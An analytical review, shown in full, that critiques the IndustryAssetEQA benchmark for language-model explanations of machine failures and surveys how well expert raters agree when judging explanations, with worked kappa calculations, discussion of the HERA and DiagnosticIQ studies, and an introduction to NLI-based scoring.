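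Shyalika and colleagues report that subject-matter experts validated the episodes and the reference answers, but the published samples for machine_56 contain several errors. For example, the diagnostic answer includes no thresholds to support its claim that three voltage figures are abnormal.

A rough baseline is available elsewhere. Ecosyste.ms' *Predictive_Maintenance_using_Machine-Learning_Microsoft_Casestudy*, a copy of a worked example using the Microsoft data, includes 24-hour averages for all 100 machines over 2015:

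| 24-hour figure | machine_56 | Average of all machines | Standard deviation | Distance from average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean voltage | 169.06 | 170.78 | 4.72 | −0.4 standard deviations |
| Variation in voltage | 17.86 | 14.92 | 2.26 | +1.3 |
| Mean pressure | 124.67 | 100.86 | 4.74 | +5.0 |
| Mean vibration | 39.26 | 40.38 | 2.06 | −0.5 |

This baseline isn't ideal, since it mixes four machine models and includes periods before failures, but the voltages look ordinary against it. The minimum voltage, 139, is about what one would expect from 22 hourly readings with the dataset's usual spread. The pressure is the unusual reading, and the reference answer doesn't mention it. The three voltage figures are the first three features in the episode's record, so the program may have taken them in order without checking their relevance.

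The two fault profiles for comp3 probably conflict for a simple reason as well. Somebody, or some program, seems to have attached comp4's profile to comp3. The diagnostic reference answer for machine_56 has the same bearing profile as the published episode for machine_73, where comp4 failed. That profile fits machine_73, whose mean vibration is 4.5 standard deviations above average. The sample prompt for machine_56 has the blocked-line profile instead, so a model that followed the prompt correctly would disagree with the reference answer about what had gone wrong.

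The examples for the same machine contain two smaller mistakes. First, the reference answer to the temporal question gives two distinct error types, but the label stored with it is 0, and the sample for the action question also records no errors in the window. Second, the sample prompt calls comp3 "compressor 3", although "comp" stands for "component" in the Microsoft data. The 24-hour window has only 22 hourly readings, but this is harmless. A copy of the data on Hugging Face confirms that they start at 6 a.m. on 1 January 2015, three hours after the window opens.

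More fundamentally, the worked example labels its parts only as comp1 to comp4. Nothing in it identifies comp3 as a valve or comp4 as a bearing, and because the data are simulated, there is no real part to inspect. The physical description comes from the FMEA profile that Shyalika and colleagues attached. They acknowledge that their reference answers are interpretations of the supplied evidence under a "closed-world assumption", meaning they treat this evidence as all there is to know. A model that writes "check the discharge valve for sticking" may be faithful to that evidence, but the benchmark can't test whether it describes a real machine correctly.

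These errors don't affect every score. The entailment check compares the model's sentences with the evidence, not with the reference explanations. The wrong count would affect accuracy on temporal questions, but the main results don't include accuracy on descriptive or temporal questions. Five sample questions and answers about one machine are too few to estimate how many of the 43,231 answers have errors.

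### Results by configuration

Shyalika and colleagues compared five configurations. The first, the plain model, received the question and a prose summary of the episode. The second received the episode's features, and the third also received the knowledge graph's entries. The fourth had to cite its sources in JSON and pass the verifier. The full system added the risk simulator. In each cell below, the first number is for GPT-4o-mini and the second is for Claude Sonnet 4.

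| Configuration | Valid structure | Valid citations | Diagnostic label matches | Direction of risk matches | Entailment pass rate | Claim precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| With episode | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
| With episode and graph | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
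| With required citations | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| Full system | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.74 |

The entailment pass rate comes from applying the NLI model roberta-large-mnli to single sentences at the threshold of 0.80. Such models have their own weaknesses with numbers and technical text. For claim precision, software extracts individual claims and looks them up in the episodic store and the knowledge graph.

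Adding the knowledge graph produced the largest rise in the entailment pass rate, from 0.23 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The graph gives the model better information, but it also enlarges the evidence against which the NLI model checks each sentence, and the score can't separate these two effects. A model that copies "high pressure indicates a restriction" from the graph gets credit for an entailed sentence, even though this is a general fact about equipment rather than a finding about machine_56. Claim precision has the same problem because it counts statements linking symptoms to failures, which the graph can confirm for any machine.

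The plain model's 0.08 is also hard to interpret. Shyalika and colleagues define the evidence for the check as the episode facts and FMEA knowledge in the prompt, but the plain model's prompt has only a prose summary. The plain model therefore either had less evidence to support its sentences, if the checker used only that summary, or was tested against facts it hadn't seen, if the checker used the full evidence. Either way, the rise from 0.08 to 0.72 combines the benefit of having more evidence with any improvement in how carefully the model uses it.

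The scores for structure and citations mostly reflect what the prompt asked for. According to the appendix, the first three configurations were not required to produce structured output, yet the structure score counts every reply that isn't in the right JSON format as a failure. This conflicts with the main text, according to which all models received a strict JSON contract. If the appendix is right, the rise in the structure score from 0.52 to 0.82 shows that a model follows a format more often when asked to. Software that reads the replies needs that format, but following it isn't evidence of fewer overclaims.

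Even with the full system, about a third of GPT-4o-mini's claims and a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4's were unsupported. The paper gives no entailment or precision scores by type of question, so these claims could be harmless remarks about readings or serious errors about causes. The rates also describe models that are now old, since GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025.

### What the counterfactual score measures

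GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the reference direction of risk in 45% of cases without the simulator and 88% with it. The reference direction also comes from the simulator, so in the full system the model had already been given the direction it was scored on, and it still failed to report that direction in 12% of cases. Shyalika and colleagues state that they measure agreement with a surrogate model and not "causal ground truth". Experts reviewed a sample of the simulator's directions for plausibility, but nobody checked the predictions by maintaining real machines.

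The scores without the simulator are puzzling too. Shyalika and colleagues describe 0.45 as near chance, but there are three possible directions (increase, decrease and no change), and the paper doesn't give the share of each in the reference answers. In the sample question, the intervention is a fresh service, which most people would guess lowers a part's risk of failure. If most of the questions are like this, a program that always answered "decrease" would score well above 0.45. The score also stays at exactly 0.45 for one model and 0.44 for the other across four configurations, which is odd because the prompts are very different.

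The numbers for machine_56 give further reason to doubt the simulator. Its regression gives the episode a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ of being healthy. Yet the simulated service removes nearly all the risk, while the pressure stays five standard deviations above average. In a logistic regression, each extra hour since maintenance multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. Assuming that the published samples come from the same fitted model, one can work out the smallest factor that would produce this result:

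1. Before the change, the odds of a comp3 failure against "healthy" are about 10⁴³ to 1, which has a natural logarithm of about 99.
2. After the change, the risk rounds to 0.000, so it is below 0.0005, and the logarithm of the odds is below about −7.6.
3. The logarithm therefore falls by at least 106 over 477 hours, or 0.22 per hour.
4. Each extra hour without maintenance multiplies the odds of failure by at least 1.25, and each extra day multiplies them by more than 200.

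This is far too steep for the data. The maintenance records on Ecosyste.ms list 808 replacements of comp3 across 100 machines in 2014 and 2015, or about eight per machine, and only 131 failures of comp3 in 2015. Machines routinely go much longer than 477 hours (20 days) between replacements without a failure. The regression may have fitted the episodes too closely, or the published samples may contain an error. Either way, an operator told that maintenance would have cut the risk from 100% to zero would be badly misled, even if the language model had copied the numbers perfectly.

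### The ablations

In an ablation, researchers remove one component at a time to see how much it contributes. Shyalika and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini:

| Component removed | Entailment pass rate | Full pass | Direction of risk matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Risk simulator | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Required citations | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
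| Episodic memory | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The most dramatic result is that "full pass" fell from 0.89 to 0.19 when citations were not required. Shyalika and colleagues conclude that numeric predictions without verifiable grounding are unsafe. But the caption of the ablation results defines full pass as the average of the scores for structure, citations and diagnostic label, while the appendix defines it as the share of answers that pass every applicable check, which is a much harder test.

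Neither definition gives exactly 0.89 for the full system. Its three scores average 0.90, and the share of answers passing every check can't exceed 0.88, because 12% fail on structure alone. The ablated system's 0.19 doesn't fit the first definition, an average, if the main results are right. They give an average of 0.62 for the configuration with the episode and graph but no required citations. That configuration differs from the ablated system only in lacking the simulator, and there is no obvious reason why adding a simulator would lower the average to 0.19. A score of 0.19 is quite possible under the second definition, so the 0.89 may be an average and the 0.19 the share of answers that passed every check.

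If the score were defined consistently, removing the citation requirement would probably still lower it a lot. But much of that fall would be automatic, because this ablation also removes the instruction to reply in JSON, which the score requires. The fall in the entailment pass rate from 0.72 to 0.42 is better evidence that citations help, since free text can pass that check. However, a similar configuration in the main results, without citations or the simulator, has a pass rate of 0.56.

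Removing the simulator from the full system should give the fourth configuration in the main results, but the entailment pass rate is 0.59 in one place and 0.63 in the other, and the risk-direction score is 0.49 in the first and 0.45 in the second. With 3,155 counterfactual questions, a gap of 0.04 is about three standard errors, so sampling error probably doesn't explain it. Differences of a few points between configurations are therefore not reliable.

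The knowledge graph's effect also differs between the main results and the ablations. Adding the graph leaves GPT-4o-mini's structure and citation scores unchanged and raises its label score by 0.02, but removing it from the full system cuts full pass from 0.89 to 0.35. Removing it also reduces agreement with the simulator from 0.88 to 0.61, although the simulator's regression runs on the episode's features and doesn't need the graph. The ablations are consistent with every component helping, but they can't establish how much each contributes.

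The only significance test for the automatic scores compares the two language models on the Microsoft data. Their scores differed significantly on descriptive, diagnostic and counterfactual questions, but not on temporal questions (p = 0.14) or action questions (p = 0.93). Shyalika and colleagues take the action result as a sign that choosing a different model isn't enough to improve recommendations. That may be true of these two models, but the test doesn't show that a much stronger model would make no difference.

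### The expert ratings

Ten experts rated 22 question-answer pairs without being told which system had written each answer. They judged whether the question was answerable, how well the answer was grounded in data, how ambiguous it was, whether it stayed within scope, and how severely it overclaimed.

| Measure | Plain model | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged answerable | 46% | 97% |
| Mean data grounding, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
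| Severe overclaims | 28% | 2% |

Shyalika and colleagues report a 45-point gain in answerability, but 97 minus 46 is 51. They also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 and describe it as substantial agreement between the experts, but do not state which judgments it covers.

The percentages must be shares of individual ratings. The paper describes the 2% as a share of responses, but one response out of 22 would be 4.5%. It doesn't give the number of ratings per system. If each expert rated 22 answers from each system, there were 220 ratings per system, of which about 62 were severe for one system and 4 for the other. If the 22 pairs were split evenly between the systems, there were 110 ratings for each, of which about 31 and 2 were severe.

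Ten ratings of one answer also provide less information than ratings of ten different answers. If an answer contains an obvious overclaim, most of the experts will mark it, and the 62 severe ratings might come from only six or seven bad answers. A standard correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of ratings per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between ratings of the same answer. Taking the kappa of 0.63 as a rough value for *ρ*, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.63, or 6.67. The 220 ratings are then worth about 33 independent ones, and 110 are worth about 16. The resulting 95% intervals are:

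| Assumption | Plain model | Full system | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 220 independent ratings per system | 22% to 34% | 1% to 5% | 20 to 32 points |
| 220 ratings, correlated within each answer | 16% to 45% | 0.3% to 14% | 9 to 43 points |
| 110 ratings, correlated within each answer | 12% to 52% | 0.1% to 22% | 1 to 50 points |

These intervals use approximate methods that are less reliable for very small samples, and they don't account for differences between experts. If both systems answered the same questions, a paired analysis could give a narrower interval for the difference. The full system still does better under all three assumptions. But the data can't rule out a severe overclaim rate of 10% or more for the full system, and the difference between 2% and 10% would matter to a plant manager.

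The sample is also small for the range of questions it covers. Shyalika and colleagues spread the 22 pairs over four datasets and five question types. C-MAPSS has no counterfactual or action questions, which leaves 18 combinations with little more than one pair each. The experts therefore saw few recommendations, and the paper gives no separate rate for them. It also omits the rates of mild and moderate overclaims, so reducing an overclaim from severe to moderate would count as much as eliminating it.

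Blinding may not have worked well. The full system's answers cite episode identifiers and give risks to three decimal places, while the plain model writes general prose, so an expert could probably tell them apart after a few examples. The precise numbers may also have made answers seem better grounded. An expert who didn't know how the regression worked might accept the claim that maintenance would reduce the risk from 1.000 to 0.000 because it came with a source.

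The panel rated only the plain model and the full system, not the intermediate configurations. Shyalika and colleagues credit the reduction in overclaims to required citations, task-specific prompts, and the simulator, but the panel's ratings cannot show whether these features were responsible or the model simply needed to see the data. A fairer comparison would give the plain model the same readings and engineering knowledge, along with a one-sentence instruction to claim nothing beyond them.

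### The pilot

Shyalika and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The simulator assumes that relationships in past data still hold after an intervention. The knowledge graph may miss rare failures and the peculiarities of individual machines, and fixed windows can miss slow deterioration. The full system also takes more engineering work and computing time than a language model alone.

The IndustryAssetEQA study tested its system only offline, and no operator used the answers to make a decision. The study therefore can't show whether the system leads people to trust correct advice or reject bad advice. The researchers were preparing a controlled pilot to measure delays, how often operators agree with the system, how often it passes a case to a person, and how often it makes unsupported claims. They also planned to use the pilot's data to calibrate the counterfactual estimates. An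 operator who accepts a wrong but well-cited answer would still count as agreeing, so the pilot would have to record what technicians found when they opened the machine to separate correct agreement from mistaken agreement.

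## How far experts agree when they rate explanations

The severe overclaim rates of 28% and 2% in the IndustryAssetEQA study come from the judgments of ten experts. If ten other experts would have marked different answers as severe overclaims, the rates reflect the choice of experts as much as the systems. Researchers can check for this by having several people rate the same explanations independently and measuring how well the ratings match. In the studies closest to machine diagnosis, agreement is often not much better than chance.

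### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of explanations that two raters place in the same category. It is easy to understand but misleadingly high when most explanations fall in one category. If two raters each picked 2 explanations out of 100 at random and called them severe overclaims, they would still agree on about 96, because both would leave most explanations unflagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

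κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' rates for each category, summed over the categories. Here that is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. On an ordered scale, such as none, mild, moderate and severe, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more:

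weighted κ = 1 − (mean penalty observed ÷ mean penalty expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the distance between the two ratings. Ratings of "none" and "severe" are three steps apart, so their penalty is nine times that of ratings one step apart.

Fleiss' kappa handles panels of more than two. For each explanation, one computes the share of rater pairs that agree:

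pair agreement = Σ *c*(*c* − 1) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of raters, *c* is the number who chose a given category, and the sum runs over the categories. If three of ten experts call an explanation severe and seven don't, the share is (3 × 2 + 7 × 6) ÷ (10 × 9), or 0.53. The observed agreement in Cohen's formula is then the average of this share over all explanations. To get the chance agreement, we square each category's proportion of all ratings and add the squares.

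Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (mean disagreement between ratings of the same explanation ÷ mean disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset)

With Krippendorff's alpha, researchers can choose a measure of disagreement that suits their rating scale. Alpha also works when some ratings are missing, which helps if each panel member rates only some of the explanations.

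### When overclaims are rare

Kappa depends on how common overclaims are as well as on how carefully people rate them. Suppose two raters both check 100 explanations from each of two systems and disagree about two explanations per system. Each rater flags 2 explanations from the better system as severe overclaims and 28 from the worse one, the same rates as in the IndustryAssetEQA study.

| | Better system | Worse system |
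| --- | --- | --- |
| Both raters flag | 1 | 27 |
| Only one rater flags | 2 | 2 |
| Neither flags | 97 | 71 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 96.1% | 59.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Share of a rater's flags that the other confirms | 50% | 96% |

The kappa of 0.49 reflects a real weakness in the ratings rather than a quirk of the formula. The last row shows that the raters confirm only half of each other's flags for the better system, so they have not established which of its explanations are severe overclaims.

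Disagreement between the raters matters for some comparisons and not others. The gap between the two systems' overclaim rates is 26 points whether an overclaim counts only when both raters flag it (the strict rule) or when at least one does (the lenient rule). But the better system's rate is 1% under the strict rule and 3% under the lenient one, so the worse system overclaims 27 times as often under the strict rule and about 10 times as often under the lenient one. If a third system had a rate of 3% under the strict rule, two raters and 100 explanations would not be enough to show that it was worse than the better system.

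Switching to Gwet's AC1 doesn't solve the problem. For two categories, it takes the chance agreement to be 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of flags. It gives 0.98 for the better system and 0.97 for the worse one, which hides the unconfirmed flags. AC1 is still useful as a check. *CrossHallu* (2026) compares a model's labels with a person's and reports 0.82 for both coefficients, so an imbalance between categories probably isn't distorting the result. For rare overclaims, the counts in the first three rows of the table are more informative than any coefficient.

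Pooling several systems can make agreement look better than it is for any one of them. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, had two reviewers rate 420 explanations of program code, half from GPT-5.4 and half from the weaker DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B. The reviewers agreed on 83.1% of the correctness labels, with a kappa of 0.501. From the published counts, one can work out the limits for each model:

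| Explanations rated | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (210) | 97% to 98% | about 0 to 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B (210) | 68% to 69% | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Both together (420) | 83.1% | 0.501 |

The pooled kappa is higher than the kappa for either model alone because it also reflects the reviewers' agreement that one model is better than the other. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 from Shyalika and colleagues may be inflated in the same way if it covers both of their systems.

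When faults are rare, it is also hard to find enough examples to rate. In *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 reviews of scientific papers and found hallucinations in only about 1.7%. The IndustryAssetEQA study has 22 question-answer pairs. At the *HalluPeer* rate, a random sample of 22 texts would have a 68% chance of containing no hallucinations. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) included more faulty translations than occur in practice so that there were enough to evaluate.

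Using a sample with many overclaims is sensible, but the resulting kappa doesn't carry over to normal use. Suppose each rater independently flags 95% of real overclaims and 1% of sound explanations. If half of the explanations in the sample are overclaims, kappa is 0.89. If only 2% are, kappa falls to 0.62, and about a third of the raters' flags are false alarms.

### High marks from experts who disagree

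Experts can all think well of a model's explanations overall and still disagree about which ones are good. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 118 rules that engineers wrote for equipment such as chillers, boilers and pumps. A rule fires when sensor readings meet its conditions for long enough, and a model then has to choose the matching maintenance action from a list. Five domain experts scored 27 of mistral-large's rationales for its answers from 0 to 10, considering whether each one cited the right operating principles and matched how a technician would reason.

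Most ratings were favourable, but the weighted kappa between pairs of experts was only 0.22 to 0.28. De Silva and colleagues call this moderate agreement, though the usual label for such values is "fair". They attribute the spread largely to one outlying expert and report much closer agreement among the other four. But if the range covers all ten pairs, no pair among those four can have had a kappa above 0.28.

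The paper's consensus figures have a similar problem. The appendix reports consensus at a threshold of 8 for about 85% of annotators and 75% of pairs, but the main text gives the 85% figure for pairs. If the appendix means that 85% of individual ratings were 8 or higher, two experts who each gave such ratings at random 85% of the time would both do so 72% of the time, which is barely below the reported 75%.

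Favourable ratings also don't show that a model follows the logic of a rule. In another test, De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in each rule, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "None of the above", which was now the right answer. None of the eight models chose it more than 24% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the original benchmark, still chose the original answer in 63% of cases.

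The experts rated mistral-large, which wasn't one of the eight models and might have done better than they did. That's unlikely, because the related models mistral-medium and mistral-small kept the old answer about half the time. Some old answers may also still be reasonable after the reversal, since a badly calibrated sensor can read too high or too low, but De Silva and colleagues checked the altered questions by hand. The experts rated only rationales for unaltered rules. A model that ignores the direction of a comparison can still produce a convincing rationale for those, because its remembered answer happens to fit.

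### Claims that a rater won't judge

Raters may also disagree about whether they can judge a claim at all. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that measures graphene devices at very low temperatures and draws conclusions from the data. In six sessions run by Fable 5 and Opus 5, the agent had to work out how the graphene layers were stacked. Another model extracted the agent's claims and split them into items that a person could check. Co-authors Aaron Sharpe and Sandesh Kalantre graded 212 of the items as correct, partly correct, wrong or unverifiable. The items did not identify the session. Sharpe had measured the devices before the agent did, while Kalantre had not seen the notebooks from any session.

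On the 145 items that both experts graded, they gave the same grade 65% of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.383. Gomez and colleagues had predicted at least 70% agreement in a sealed document. A correct explanation scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Of the 51 disagreements, 42 were by half a point and 9 were by a full point. Squaring these differences gives a mean penalty of (42 × 0.25 + 9 × 1) ÷ 145, or 0.134, compared with about 0.218 expected by chance. The nine full-point disagreements contributed nearly half of the observed penalty.

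The two experts' agreement also varied with the kind of claim. Kappa was 0.529 for decisions about what to measure, 0.336 for inferences from the data and 0.292 for final verdicts, although there were only 20 verdict items. The inferences and verdicts are the most similar to a diagnosis of a machine.

These figures leave out 67 items that at least one expert considered unverifiable. Sharpe marked 24 items unverifiable and Kalantre marked 51, but only 8 items were marked by both, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Their kappa on whether an item could be judged at all is about 0.07. If "unverifiable" counts as a fourth grade, their raw agreement falls from 65% to 48%. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), on errors in descriptions of images, similarly reports that annotators agree more on details when the calculation covers only cases where they already agree on something broader.

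Gomez and colleagues also drop unverifiable items from the agent's score, which can change it a lot. Suppose an explanation has ten items, of which six are correct, one is wrong and three are unverifiable. Its score is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, if the three are dropped, but 0.60 if they count as unsupported. A model could therefore raise its score by replacing wrong statements with unverifiable ones, which a measure of overclaiming should discourage.

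How unverifiable items are counted may even affect the study's comparison between sessions. Four sessions had access to a knowledge base of laboratory methods and two did not. Kalantre graded all four higher than the other two, but the lowest score with the knowledge base was 0.804 and the highest without it was 0.802. Kalantre considered 11 items unverifiable in the first of these sessions (between 19% and 26% of its items) and only 2 in the second (at most 7%). Counting these items as unsupported would lower the scores to roughly 0.6 to 0.65 and 0.75 respectively, ignoring how the study weights claims, and would probably reverse their order. Sharpe's grades separate the two groups more clearly.

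Counting every item a rater couldn't verify as unsupported can also be wrong. Kalantre hadn't seen the notebooks, which may have contained the evidence for some of the items he couldn't verify. An evaluator should therefore ask raters to distinguish "the evidence does not settle this" from "I can't tell", because only the first is a finding about the explanation.

### Experts and lay readers

A rater's expertise can affect which system appears more accurate. In October 2025, Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared template text with text from an OpenAI model (the paper names both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). Both kinds of text explained the predictions of programs that assess loan applications and the risk of diabetes. Nine experts in AI and eleven lay people rated explanations from 20 dialogues on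 a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings for factual correctness were:

| Raters and explanations | Template | Language model | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, all explanations | 4.54 | 3.82 | below 0.01 |
| Lay raters, all explanations | 3.59 | 3.79 | 0.42 |
| Experts, importance of each input | 4.55 | 2.35 | below 0.01 |
| Lay raters, importance of each input | 3.91 | 3.29 | 0.09 |

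Overall, experts ranked the templates as more accurate and lay raters ranked the model's text as more accurate, but the difference in the lay raters' scores is small enough to be chance. The data are better evidence that lay raters missed a difference than that they saw the opposite one. For explanations of how much each input mattered, both groups gave the templates higher average accuracy scores, but lay raters still preferred the model's text when asked to choose between the two. The researchers had flipped the axis of the underlying chart to make it easier for people to read, and the model sometimes read the bars backwards.

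Raters within each group also disagreed. Feustel and colleagues used only the three most consistent raters in each group, but even these raters hardly agreed on factual correctness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for lay people. They partly agreed on coherence, meaning whether an explanation fitted the conversation, with alphas of 0.47 and 0.49.

An average over about 125 ratings can still show that experts tend to trust one kind of text less. It can't show whether a particular explanation is wrong, which is what a plant operator needs to know. The significance tests also treat the ratings as independent, although they come from only 20 dialogues. These experts knew about AI, not about lending or diabetes, so the study doesn't show how specialists in those subjects would have rated the text.

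### Why raters disagree

Raters disagree partly because they know different things. One rationale from mistral-large concerned a pump whose motor drive stayed at its average output while the pressure was well away from its target. The model took the steady output as a sign of stable operation and blamed the pressure sensors. An expert gave this 2 out of 10, explaining that the rule looks for a drive that should be changing speed but isn't, perhaps because someone left it in manual mode. A rater who didn't know the rule's purpose could easily have found the rationale convincing.

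Experts can also disagree when it is unclear which evidence they should use. For the claim that pressure was high in machine_56, an expert who judges only by the three supplied numbers has no baseline and should call the claim open. Another who remembers typical pressures from the same dataset will call it supported, and both are right by their own standard. When everyone has the same reference answers and evidence, agreement can be very high. Two annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) checked the responses of 17 models against verified answers, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. But checking against a known answer is easier than diagnosing a machine, so better evidence alone would probably not bring machine experts to that level of agreement.

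Claim splitting changes both what people rate and the agreement statistics calculated from their ratings. Sharpe and Kalantre received the same items, so differences in splitting can't explain their disagreements. But when Gomez and colleagues averaged the item grades within each claim, exact agreement fell from 65% to 45%, because an average can take more values than a single grade. Weighted kappa rose from 0.383 to 0.508, because many of the remaining differences were small. If raters each split the text themselves, two people could give different scores without disagreeing about any facts.

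Raters may also agree that there is a fault but disagree about how bad it is. In one HERA session, the agent fitted a physical model to data that both experts considered poor. Sharpe called the fits "terrible" and marked the item wrong. Kalantre thought the data "too coarse" for any such fitting and marked the item partly correct. In general, Sharpe lowered the grade for poor data before judging the reasoning, whereas Kalantre graded the reasoning and noted the caveat that the agent should have given. The experts in *DiagnosticIQ* similarly differed over how much detail a rationale needed, especially for pumps, boilers and power distribution units.

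A difference in raters' thresholds can substantially change a published rate. Suppose a strict rater calls 10 of 100 explanations severe, and a lenient one calls only the worst 4 of those 10 severe. Their rankings are compatible and their raw agreement is 94%, but their kappa is 0.55, and the severe overclaim rate is either 10% or 4%. If thresholds were the only source of disagreement, the lenient rater would never give the harsher grade. Kalantre gave the higher grade in 32 of the 51 disagreements and the lower one in 19, so strictness explains only some of the disagreement. Where he gave the lower grade and left a note, his objection was about physics.

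Finally, the machine's condition may be uncertain. Two good engineers can look at the same vibration record and disagree about whether a bearing is worn. They can still agree about entailment, because both can accept that the record doesn't settle the question, and their different diagnoses are evidence that it doesn't. If raters are asked only whether an explanation is "correct", their answers mix judgments about the bearing with judgments about entailment, and some of their disagreement is about the bearing rather than the text.

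### What reduces disagreement

The most common remedy for disagreement is a codebook, a written guide that defines each category with examples. *AraHalluEval* (2025), a study of Arabic text, piloted its guide, then reworded definitions and added counterexamples for borderline cases. For explanations of machines, a codebook should also state whether raters may use their own knowledge of the equipment, how to rate hedged claims and what makes an overclaim severe. It can't give raters the knowledge they need to recognise a stuck motor drive. It can also produce agreement on a bad rule. If it requires raters to accept any claim that contains "may", kappa will be high, but the measure will miss every overclaim hedged that way.

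In a calibration round, raters practise on shared examples and compare their answers before the actual rating begins. Annotators for *HalluVerse25* (2025) had a 45-minute training session, and their kappas ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 across three languages. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which also used training and a detailed guide, reports an average of 0.83. These results are encouraging, but neither study had an untrained group for comparison. The task was also easier than rating explanations of physical systems, because annotators compared an original text with an edited version to find an inserted error. Raters can compare a model's explanation of a failing pump with a correct one only if somebody already knows why the pump is failing.

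Adjudication settles the remaining disagreements through discussion or by asking another expert. It gives each explanation a single label, which is convenient for later tests, but agreement after discussion no longer measures how well the raters agree independently. Trad and colleagues calculated their kappa of 0.501 after the reviewers had used the codebook to reconsider their disagreements, so the initial agreement was presumably lower. A junior rater may also defer to a senior one during discussion. Gomez and colleagues avoided this by keeping Sharpe's grades as the official ones and publishing Kalantre's next to them without averaging.

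When disagreement reflects real doubt, it may be better to keep it. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition on detecting hallucinations, gives the share of annotators who flagged each text, but warns that with so few annotators per text, a split vote could be chance. Expert panels have the same problem. If three out of ten experts call an explanation severe, the 95% interval for the share in a larger pool of similar experts is about 7% to 65%. The distribution is still worth publishing, because a majority vote would record both a 3-to-7 split and a unanimous "not severe" as "not severe".

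I think the most useful change would be to ask raters separately whether the evidence settles each claim, whether they believe the claim, and how much harm would follow if it were wrong. Someone who knows the instrumentation could answer the question about evidence, and an experienced operator could answer the one about harm. Nobody seems to have tested this on explanations of machines, and it would take more of the experts' time. The claim-by-claim grading in *HERA* already took Sharpe 8 to 12 hours for six sessions.

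Many published studies don't report enough for a reader to tell whether any remedy worked. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from language-processing conferences and journals between 2019 and 2024. They found:

- 27 evaluations report no agreement between raters, 20 report high agreement, 15 medium and only 2 low.
- In 11 papers, it is unclear what source the raters used to decide whether a statement was true.
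- 46 evaluations present guidelines, but only 6 include examples for the raters.
- 7 of the 27 without an agreement figure don't mention how many raters they had, and another had one rater per text.

The shortage of low agreement figures is suspicious given results like those from *DiagnosticIQ* and *HERA*. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers who find poor agreement may not report it, partly for fear that reviewers will reject the paper. They ask reviewers not to reject papers for low agreement when the raters had proper training and checks, because low agreement can reflect a difficult task. They also want each study to state what counts as evidence, whether an unverifiable statement counts as a hallucination, and how many types of error it distinguishes. Their own survey didn't measure agreement either. One author coded each paper, and two members of the team later rechecked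 all the entries.

The number of hallucination papers that mention human evaluation is still growing, but Schmidtová and colleagues found that their share of all hallucination papers is falling. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,171 papers and found that more of those from 2025 used a language model as a judge than used human evaluation.

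## Scoring by text-inference models and language-model judges

Experts rate explanations too slowly to keep up with a monitoring system that can generate thousands in a day, so researchers often use software to score them. Some use a natural language inference (NLI) model, usually a fairly small neural network. Others use an LLM judge, a general language model that scores explanations according to written instructions.

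### From two texts to a probability

The NLI model that Shyalika and colleagues used, roberta-large-mnli, handles each sentence of an explanation in three steps:

1. A program joins the evidence and the sentence into one input and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The network computes a raw score for each label: *a* for entailment, *b* for "neither" and *c* for contradiction.
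3. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

P(entailment) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ)

Suppose the raw scores are 3, 2 and −1, which give probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Entailment is the most likely label, at 0.72, but the sentence fails at a threshold of 0.80. It would pass only if entailment were at least four times as probable as the other two labels combined.

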